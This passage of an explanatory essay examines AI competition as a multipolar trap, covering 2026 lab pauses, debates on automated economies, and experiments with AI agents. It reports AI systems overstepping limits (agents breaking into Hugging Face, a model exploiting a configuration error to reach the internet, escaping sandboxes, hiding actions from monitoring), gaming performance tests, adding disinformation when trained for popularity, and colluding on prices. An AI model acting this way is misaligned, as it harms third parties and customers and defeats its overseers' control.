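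On appeal, the companies objected that Kessler had relied on a "collective" intent that belonged to no actual person. The D.C. Circuit replied that a company can intend fraud only through its employees, and found enough evidence that senior executives knew their statements were false. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Altria Group, the parent company of Philip Morris, asked the Supreme Court whether a company can have such an intent without evidence that any particular individual had it. The question is serious because the workshop that votes on each reason separately can adopt a plan that all its members oppose. But in this case the appeals court had already found evidence of intent in particular individuals. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

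Kessler found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept workable, less hazardous cigarettes off the market. The executives who had made the false statements were not on trial, because the defendants in this civil case were companies and trade bodies.

### "If we stop, others will not"

Nobody has shown that the leading AI companies have an agreement like the one of 1953. They compete openly, and their executives often say that competition limits how much they can slow down. They argue that if one company stops, the others will carry on, so the technology will arrive anyway and less careful people will control it.

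Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported, under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Part of Anthropic's reasoning was that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would determine how fast AI advances, which could make the world less safe.

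The argument combines a prediction that rivals would continue with a judgement that things would go worse without Anthropic, and both could be right. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. If only consequences matter, George should accept the job, but Williams thought this way of deciding ignored George's own convictions.

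An AI company has more influence on the race than George has on weapons research. If George takes the job, the laboratory still employs one chemist in that post, and probably a slower one than it would otherwise have hired. A company that joins the race adds a competitor. Rivals learn from its products what is possible, and its progress gives them a reason to hurry. How fast they move therefore depends partly on what the company does.

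Every developer that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make this argument, and at most one of them is right. If they all act on it, the race continues even though each claims to be in it for the sake of safety.

Even where competition excuses a company's decision to stay in the race, it doesn't excuse everything the company does there. The company still chooses how much testing it does, which models it releases, what it tells the public and which laws it supports, though rivals may make some of those choices harder.

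### The pauses of August and September 2026

The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's new policy "The end of voluntary pauses". Six months later, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had both paused some of their work, though no law required it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the company's decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July, and early evidence indicated that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack capabilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's later post "Path to Astra", it stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and kept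 its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Executives were also calling for a slower pace. A July letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Admitting evaluators probably reduces a company's lead only a little, whereas slowing down alone could reduce it much more,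 and Amodei left the pace for the industry to coordinate.

A more serious pause followed within days. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of the restricted environments. The agents found some, which the company says it has closed.

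Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

One way to read these events is that nothing compels AI companies to race. OpenAI had strong competitors throughout, yet it stopped training twice and held back a model it had meant to sell. Its managers evidently believed the company could survive a delay, so an OpenAI executive can't plausibly say that competition makes pausing impossible.

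A more sceptical reading is that the pauses were brief, with two weeks being a short time in a project that takes months, and that they followed incidents OpenAI could hardly ignore. A company whose software has broken into another company's systems also has selfish reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of regulation. Even the shelved model may have been a poor product, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions. On this reading, OpenAI paused when it was in its own interest, and the rewards for being ahead did not change.

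The sceptics are probably right about what to expect. A better test would be a long pause that lost a company customers and wasn't prompted by an embarrassing incident, and neither company has tried one yet. But a forecast needs more evidence than a judgement about blame does. If someone acted differently once under the same pressure, even for 11 days, that is enough to show that they could have done so.

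Outsiders also struggle to tell how much a pause achieved. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

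### Is it an arms race at all?

Both readings assume that a company that slows down gives something up. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned this in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". In an ordinary arms race, the country with more weapons is safer than its rival. But if advanced AI might destroy whoever builds it along with everyone else, a developer can have selfish reasons to slow down, even if others don't. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may reach the riches first or may break the ice under everybody.

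In a small model with invented numbers, the incentive to race depends on how dangerous racing is. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100 points. If both are careful or both race, each can expect 50 points. If only one races, it can expect 80 and the other 20. But each developer that races adds a separate chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

| Chance of catastrophe from each developer that races | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
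|---|---|---|
| 10% | racing brings 72, care 50 | racing brings 40.5, care 18 |
| 40% | racing brings 48, care 50 | racing brings 18, care 12 |
| 70% | racing brings 24, care 50 | racing brings 4.5, care 6 |

At 10 per cent, this is the prisoner's dilemma again, but at 70 per cent a developer should be careful even if its rival races, because racing too would mostly add to the developer's own danger.

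At 40 per cent, each developer does best by copying the other. The belief that "if we stop, others will not" can then be self-fulfilling, since each may race only because it expects the other to. A pause that rivals can verify might persuade them to be careful too. Independent evaluators would also help, because a company has little reason to believe a competitor's account of its own caution.

The developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other at 40. The more optimistic developer races whatever the other does, and the other then does better by racing too, so both race because of the lower estimate. This is a version of Anthropic's worry about careless rivals, and Grace's argument doesn't remove it. The model also leaves out everyone else, who would suffer in a catastrophe but have no say in the decision. To win the prize,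 a developer might accept a risk that the public would refuse.

Grace shows that calling the situation an arms race assumes an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous the technology is to whoever wins. She doesn't show that AI companies could slow down without losing anything. An executive who says both that AI might kill everyone and that the company must race to keep up should explain how both can be true. The executive could answer that their company would be safer than the others, but that claim needs evidence.

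### Fatalism, and what the name Moloch is good for

Critics say that talk of Moloch is fatalistic and makes people give up. If people believe no one can control the race, engineers have no reason to object and legislators have no reason to write laws. Executives can then present their own decisions as inevitable. The belief can also be self-fulfilling, as it is at 40 per cent in the table.

The history of technology gives some reason to resist it. Grace lists technologies that people have slowed or mostly left alone, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic research. In 1974, a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers were competing for discoveries, but they largely complied until the following year, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.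 The comparison is limited because far less money was at stake and relatively few laboratories could do the work.

The better reply to the charge is that Alexander invented his Moloch to explain why good intentions fail, and the explanation points to a remedy. Someone who blames the race on greedy executives will want to replace them, but if a multipolar trap causes it, their successors would face the same rivals and might soon make the same choices. In that case, a rule that binds every company can succeed where replacing the executives would not.

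The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a small example from ice hockey in 1973. At the time, most professional players in North America wore no helmet, although they knew the risk of a head injury. One player said that he didn't wear one because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do so. It would have been pointless to look for a player to blame. In 1979, the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players, and within two decades the last player without one had retired.

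Personifying the system is useful here because it stops people from looking for a culprit where there is none. It would have been harmful for tobacco, where the company presidents had written the rule that bound everyone. Before blaming a system, we need to find out whether its members would welcome a rule against what they are doing, as the hockey players did, or have been working to prevent one.

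The same check applies to AI companies. A company can stay in the race and ask for a law that would slow every company without contradicting itself, just as the hockey player could play without a helmet and vote for a rule that required one. But if its lobbyists work to weaken such a law, the company can no longer blame the race for the result.

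## Could an economy of AI firms go wrong with nobody intending it?

When a company lobbies against a safety law, outsiders can often find out who gave the order. That would be harder in an economy where AI systems managed most companies and dealt mainly with each other. Several writers have described how such an economy could harm people, or even wipe them out, without any person or machine intending it. Critics reply that this could happen only if somebody had also built machines with the wrong goals.

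### A battery company without people

*Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) starts with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve human life, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice.

The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a management program. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally the mother disappears from the story, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between automated factories. Alexander imagines this happening everywhere, until the economy builds mines, railways and perhaps spaceships that are no use to anyone.

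In his smallest example, one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose that each robot contains 10 tonnes of steel and mines enough ore to make 12 tonnes before it wears out. Every five robots then provide enough steel to build six, so the number of robots grows by a fifth each generation. The companies need no other customers, provided they have the ore and the energy. If each robot mined enough for only 9 tonnes, the number of robots would shrink until none were left.

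Alexander himself gives a good reason to doubt that such loops would form. The first companies had to sell to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. Later companies could sell to the first ones, and still later companies to them, so every company should serve human demand at least indirectly. People should also be the ultimate owners of every company, even if they own it through many layers of funds. A rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but would have little reason to.

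A loop could still form by accident. Two sellers' pricing programs once raised the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, which nobody had intended. One program kept its price just below its rival's, while the rival kept its own about 27 per cent higher than the first seller's, so both prices rose by roughly 27 per cent each round. But this loop produced nothing, and it ended when people noticed.

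Alexander also worries about long supply chains, in which each company might serve the next one's needs slightly wrongly. If each of a hundred steps lost 1 per cent of the value to people, only about 37 per cent would remain at the end. But a company that makes the wrong thing usually loses sales, which corrects many errors before they add up. Errors last when customers can't detect them or when the harm falls on other people.

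Alexander's stronger worry is about control. Companies already look for loopholes in the law, and a company with a superintelligent manager would be better at finding them. If its only goal were money, it would treat a Brazilian ban on clearing the Amazon as an obstacle to get around. He also describes a ride-hailing program that takes a cut of each fare to pay for its own computing power. The government could arrest the programmer but would have no head office to close. It could still fine drivers, which might keep most of them away.

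Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before a whole economy could form around such machines.

### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch called processes of this kind "robust agent-agnostic processes" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Such a process continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can even be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

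His main story, the "production web", goes like this:

1. Software companies sell an assistant that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Firms that automate their management make deals and deliver goods faster. Others fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.
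3. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other and with robotic factories. Together they can soon supply everything they need.
4. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so a legal system that looks for harm to consumers finds none.
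6. When people finally agree that the firms are not serving them, they already depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. Industry gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive and machines don't.

Critch then varies the scenario. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In the fastest version, the process takes little more than a year, and automated organizations give away so many houses that hardly anyone wants to stop them.

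The outcome is the same each time. Alexander's Moloch, a multipolar trap, explains why each competitor gains by giving something up. With the term "agent-agnostic", Critch adds the prediction that replacing the competitors would not change the outcome. If Steve sold his fish farm, for example, the new owner would gain as much as he did by disconnecting the filter. Critch extends this to a program replacing a person, or a bank doing what a digital currency did in an earlier version.

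The term also covers processes that aren't traps, such as the walk to the restaurant. Critch stresses that some of these processes protect people, and he mentions high-reliability organizations. Researchers have put aircraft carriers and air traffic control in this category, and in both, routines keep dangerous work safe even as the staff change.

He declines to call these processes agents because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. He looks instead for the control loop that keeps a process going. In the production web, that loop is competition, since slow firms lose business to faster ones. This suggests two remedies, which he considers complementary: people can make sure that each AI system strongly opposes pushing humans aside, or they can reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

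One admiring reader thought the story assumed that companies are more efficient than they are, because big companies can go for years without adopting the best methods. The evidence from the American retail chains and Indian textile plants supports this. Inefficiency might only delay the outcome, but a delay of ten or twenty years would give governments time to act.

The participants can also change only so much before the outcome changes. One hungry walker can take another's place and the group will still reach the restaurant, but if everyone had just eaten, they would probably go home. Critch's story therefore has to work even when every firm's AI manager faithfully serves the firm's owners. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it would work in that case.

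### Wouldn't the owners want to breathe?

Christiano accepted that competition would push firms to automate, trade with each other and produce as efficiently as possible. But competition wouldn't determine what they did with the proceeds. A firm that was truly aligned with its shareholders would compete in the same way, then use its gains for the shareholders, who need food, water and oxygen. If oxygen ran short, its AI manager would have at least as much reason to secure a supply as it had to build factories.

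He also asked why the AI managers wouldn't warn anyone, since a manager that served its board would explain where events were heading and ask for help preventing a disaster. He concluded that competition alone was not enough to explain the ending. Either the firms' AI systems were misaligned, or a new system with its own goal had formed, and Critch hadn't described such a system.

Critch might answer that firms have to reinvest everything, because owners who spend money on human needs will lose out to owners who don't. Christiano thought they would lose out far too slowly for it to matter. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owner reinvests, and the average owner reinvests 99 per cent. When the economy is 10,000 times larger, a family that reinvests 95 per cent and lives on the rest will still have about 70 per cent of its original share of total wealth.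 A family that reinvests only half will have about 1 per cent of its original share, but will be a hundred times richer.

That wealth would help only if the family could still buy what it needed. Faster-growing owners might bid up the price of land and water, or simply take them. Christiano saw war and insecure property rights as the most obvious ways such competition could do harm.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the exchange, added that governments would have AI advisers too. If these advisers were honest, they would warn political leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. A handful of powerful countries could then force a slowdown, and they have intervened in business for much weaker reasons.

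### Boards that stop checking

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his example, a company's board at first meets often with its AI manager and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the manager to make more decisions on its own. The manager may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may make harder.

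Christiano considered this a story about misalignment, because a manager that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of the problem. Critch preferred to call the manager highly aligned, since it was following an instruction to move faster, and attributed that instruction to a failure to bargain.

Part of this dispute is about a word, but it also affects what researchers should work on. Christiano wanted researchers to work on AI systems that stay faithful without constant supervision. Critch expected companies to pay for much of that work anyway, because they want machines that obey them. He thought additional researchers would do more good by helping companies and countries make agreements they could trust.

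Critch's story requires that supervision costs enough to put a company at a serious disadvantage, and that nobody has found a cheap substitute. It also requires that boards and governments notice the danger too late or fail to agree on a response. Christiano must assume that an AI manager can keep serving its board without frequent correction, and that the board can tell if it stops doing so. He must also assume that human owners keep their legal rights while machines do nearly all the work.

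Critch said the same outcome could also come about if groups with one simple aim, such as producing more, cooperated better than groups with many human values and so came to dominate them. Christiano asked for an example, and pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its trade secrets to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that two firms might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but ordinary selfish firms can do that too.

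Christiano's objection to Critch's original story is convincing, because competition alone doesn't explain why firms would let their own shareholders suffocate. The version with the boards explains this by adding a form of misalignment that competition encourages. The two remedies then support each other, since easier supervision would reduce the temptation to skip it, and a slower race would leave more time for board meetings.

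### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if Christiano is right, a firm that serves its shareholders may do nothing for people who own no shares. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to worry about those people. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions depend on people's work. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey.

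As AI systems take over this work, people lose the power to withhold it. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on workers and what they spend. A general strike would soon leave it unable to pay its bills. If automated companies supplied 95 per cent of the revenue instead, the same strike would cost it at most 5 per cent of its income, and officials would have less reason to give in.

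Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one area to speed up changes in others. Companies with high profits and few workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has more reason to listen to them. Automated media can also influence what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence over all these institutions without any AI system launching a takeover.

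On this argument, officials and managers treat people better when they need their cooperation, and neither the economy nor the state has to want anything. One can check how much they need it by asking what would stop working if people refused to cooperate. Some ministers will care about citizens whether or not the treasury needs them, but those who don't care would have less to lose by neglecting citizens it didn't need.

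This argument resembles Alexander's point that companies cannot treat workers too badly while they need them, but it also applies to governments and culture. It partly avoids Christiano's objection, because people without property could lose most of their bargaining power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Governments funded by oil offer a partial test, since they depend less on taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little evidence that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners in rich countries also receive a lot of public money without working, in part because they vote.

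These cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the need for people's work, at least for a while. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and police, and pensioners have children and grandchildren who work. No country has yet tried to govern well while needing almost nobody.

### AI advisers competing for one user

Other researchers have used mathematical models to ask when competition among AI systems would help people. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user who gets advice from several AI systems, each with different interests from hers. None of them has to be well aligned. The important assumption is that some weighted mix of their interests comes close to the user's own. In symbols, for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*,

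|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

Here *u* is the user's payoff, U₁ to Uₖ are the payoffs of the *k* advisers, and the weights *w* are non-negative. The constant *c* doesn't affect which action is best, and ε is the largest error allowed.

One of the paper's examples is a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies have paid for. Each model counts the patient's health but also favours its sponsor's drug. In this version, with invented figures, the sponsor's drug gets 4 extra points:

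| | Benefit to the patient | Score from A's model | Score from B's model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Rest | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the doctor has to choose between the two drugs, the assumption holds exactly. The average overstates each drug's benefit by 2 points, so it ranks them correctly even though A's model ranks the wrong one first. But if rest is also an option, the average ranks drug B first when rest would be better. No other weights would put rest first, because both models are biased toward prescribing a drug. Competition can cancel biases in different directions, but not a bias that all the advisers share.

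Competition helps because an adviser can win the user over with better advice. Suppose she tests all the advisers, picks the best and still does much worse than she could. Since her interests are a mix of theirs, at least one adviser would also gain from the outcome that is best for her and could bring it about by advising her honestly, so the situation is not an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of this kind, her payoff is within 2ε of what she would get with a perfectly aligned adviser.

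Collecting advice from rivals who ignore each other isn't enough. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. She scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence mixes half the guilty defendants in with the innocent ones, so that she acquits the whole group. She averages 5/3 instead of 2 because she frees a guilty person in one trial out of three. The theorem implies that she will get the full 2 if the lawyers respond to each other.

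The assumption could also hold if developers all aim at the user's interests but make independent mistakes, because the mistakes would then average out. With ten possible actions, ten possible states of the world and an allowed error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the paper's formula requires 415 models for 95 per cent confidence. Fewer might be enough in practice, but companies train their models on similar data, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

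In a test on film ratings, the researchers had an AI model rate films using 100 variants of a prompt. The best weighted mix of the ratings had over 70 per cent less squared error than the best single variant, but the simple average did worse than that variant. So a good mix may exist even when none of its parts is good. The main results require a user who can judge the advisers accurately, and the theoretical model leaves out bystanders whom the advice she follows might harm.

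### When prices discourage AI agents from cheating

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) includes harm to others in its analysis. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in his own name, imagines firms that each give an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent can use it for the firm's work or divert it to something the owner never asked for, such as passing a performance test without doing the job. Its objective includes both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorized task.

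Falling wages can limit this diversion. If AI agents everywhere divert capacity, less useful AI work gets done, so firms want fewer human workers to go with it and wages fall. With cheaper human labour, each unit of useful AI work adds more to profit, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. An agent can have a misaligned objective and still not act on it if the profit it would give up is worth more to it than a better score.

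But diversion also raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, for instance when agents damage systems that many firms share. Pinter assumes that a disaster destroys income but doesn't affect the agents' scores. Agents that expect a disaster therefore divert more, because useful work is worth less to them while cheating is worth just as much.

With one set of numbers, chosen as an illustration, the same economy has three equilibria. A disaster in this example destroys 99 per cent of output. The last two columns follow from Pinter's formulas:

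| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of income people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| about 3% | 14% | 86% |
| about 35% | 83% | 18% |
| about 87% | 99% | 2% |

The agents have the same objectives in all three rows. The outcomes differ because each agent diverts more when it expects the others to divert more. The middle outcome is unstable, meaning that small errors in the agents' expectations would grow. If the agents cared somewhat less about their scores, diversion would stop, and if they cared somewhat more, only the worst outcome would remain.

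To estimate how serious the problem might be, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. Those answers aren't measurements, so the paper is more useful for showing which conditions matter. Market discipline requires agents that care about profit. The paper also assumes that disasters don't lower the agents' scores, and the vicious circle would weaken or disappear without that assumption.

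Pinter finds that firms in an economy with one industry may build too much AI capacity, because each ignores the risk it adds for the others. With two industries, they may build too little in one of them, so building less AI is not always the right policy. If all firms spend more on checking their agents, useful AI work increases and wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and partly undoes the benefit. People can still be better off if all firms together shift a little money from new capacity to checking.

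### Companies that AI systems run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect competition to produce a new kind of company, one run by AI systems that acts as a single coherent agent. They start with a legal puzzle. A user asks an AI assistant to speed up her internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults programs from other developers, and some of them connect to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can say which one did it or even how many there were.

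Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and every action in its name would need a digital key. Whoever held the main key could give other programs limited permission, for example to spend up to $100. The law wouldn't need to count the programs, because anything they did with the company's key would be treated as an act of the company.

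Arbel and colleagues argue that this would push each A-corp towards a consistent set of goals. Its AI managers need money and computing power to achieve anything. A manager trying to book a flight to Istanbul won't give full control to a program trying to book one to Copenhagen. It might let that program look up taxis to the airport, then trust it with more later. An A-corp that hands its key to the wrong program will waste its money, run out of computing power and disappear. The survivors will tend to be A-corps whose managers have the same goals as each other, and they will obey the law if fines would get in the way of those goals.

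The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on the legal and technical system the three propose. If programs could get computing power without an A-corp, losing the A-corp's property would matter less to them. Selection must also be fairly strict, but human companies often survive for years with divided management. Fines deter only a company with enough to lose. One with $1 million in the bank may risk a fraud that would bring in $10 million, unless the courts can also hold its owners liable.

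Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, which may differ from those of its human owners. Selection would then have turned a loose collection of programs into a system with a coherent goal that no person gave it. Such a firm could be the goal-directed system that Christiano found missing from Critch's story.

### Who chooses the winners?

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on who decides which AI systems succeed and what the deciders can see. In the model by Collina and colleagues, the advisers serve the user because she tests them and picks one. If an automated purchasing program took her place, the theorem would still apply, but the advisers would compete to meet the program's criteria. If the program selected only for low prices and fast delivery, it would get them, even if the suppliers were draining a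 river to provide them.

Competition erodes aims, as Critch fears, when buyers reward speed and don't see or care what a company gave up for it. In Pinter's model, it restrains misconduct when agents lose something they value by cheating. It creates new goal-holders, as Arbel and colleagues expect, when an AI-run company can own what it needs and lose it through bad management. All three could happen at the same battery company, with its AI managers becoming more united and stealing less while the board gradually stopped checking what they did.

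Arbel and colleagues welcome coherent A-corps because a fine can deter a company that has a goal and something to lose. But an A-corp, like a company with human managers, could hire lobbyists to fight the rules or move its computing to a country with weaker laws.

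## What have experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents shown?

The A-corp is still a proposal, but groups of AI agents already exist. Researchers have had language models compete for customers, set prices and work together as consultants. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned, and most of them joined an attack on another company. In each case, the harm could have come from an aim that every agent held, from a designer's aim, or from the way an organization divided up its work, without anyone holding such an aim.

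### Training models to win over an audience

In "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou tested whether training language models to win customers, votes or attention also makes them less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each simulated person commented on the two messages and chose one.

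El and Zou tried two kinds of training. In the simpler one, they trained the model to produce more messages like the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. In the other, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then made trained and untrained versions compete on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content.

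The most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media. After text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after text feedback.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
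| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Some of the falsehoods were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, when the news story reported at least 78.

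Nine of the ten rates went up, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter even as the posts became more popular. The two models' rates also ended up much closer together than they had started. One possible explanation, which El and Zou didn't test, is that the training moved both models towards a style this audience liked, and Llama had been inventing more than that style required.

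Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the word "bargain", which suggests that the models gained success by giving up honesty. After the simpler kind of training, the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but the trained model won only 50.08 per cent of its contests against the untrained one. The paper's summary also combines results from two models, pairing Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation.

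El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The model had evidently learned something that also works on human customers, but the check doesn't show that false claims persuaded them.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but their training did not reward it. El and Zou describe an audience that saw only the two messages, so it could not tell that the silicone was made up. Customers, like the coffee drinkers in Alexander's essay, can punish only the faults they notice.

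Nobody involved wanted more disinformation, but El and Zou designed the optimizing process. They chose to reward only popularity, and no rival pushed them into it. Even the two messages that competed during training came from the same model. The experiment therefore shows what selection pressure can do, but it doesn't show a market producing the same result without a designer. El and Zou could have added a penalty for false claims without losing anything to a competitor. A company that trained its advertising model this way would have real competitors, but it could blame them only if honest advertising actually reduced its sales.

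### Pricing agents that avoid a price war

AI agents can also harm customers by competing too little. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and its own profits and leave notes for itself, but it couldn't communicate with its rival. The economists told the agents to seek high long-run profits and did not mention collusion.

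The agents nevertheless kept prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. When the researchers added a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales, prices fell, though not to the competitive level. The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

This is the reverse of a race to the bottom. For example, the owners of the two mineral springs each earn $16 a day if they compete and $18 if they both sell less. An owner who secretly sells 45 bottles instead of 30 earns $20.25 that day. But if the other owner then returns to competing permanently, the cheat earns $16 on every later day instead of $18.

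The owners on the polluted lake all lost by giving in to a temptation of this kind. With the spring owners, as with the cigarette companies, coordination is the problem rather than the solution. When the spring owners resist the temptation, they gain $4 a day between them, but their customers lose $14 because they pay more per bottle and buy fewer bottles.

In later experiments, agents found other ways to avoid competing. Language Log connects "Moloch's Bargain" with economists' work on AI agents that fix prices and divide up markets. In one such study, by Ryan Lin and colleagues (2024), agents that could sell several products tended to specialize, so that each came to dominate a different one. Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) put language models in a double auction, the kind of market in which Gode and Sunder's random traders had done well. Sellers colluded more when they could send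 each other messages, and some models colluded more readily than others.

In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines, with instructions to do whatever it took to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices.

The agents running the vending machines had a joint plan, which one proposed and the others accepted, while the agents in the 2024 experiment had no such plan. Each pursued profit, as its designers had told it to, and prices ended up high because each took the other's likely reaction into account. Competition law in most countries forbids rivals to agree on prices, but generally allows the same high prices if each firm arrives at them independently.

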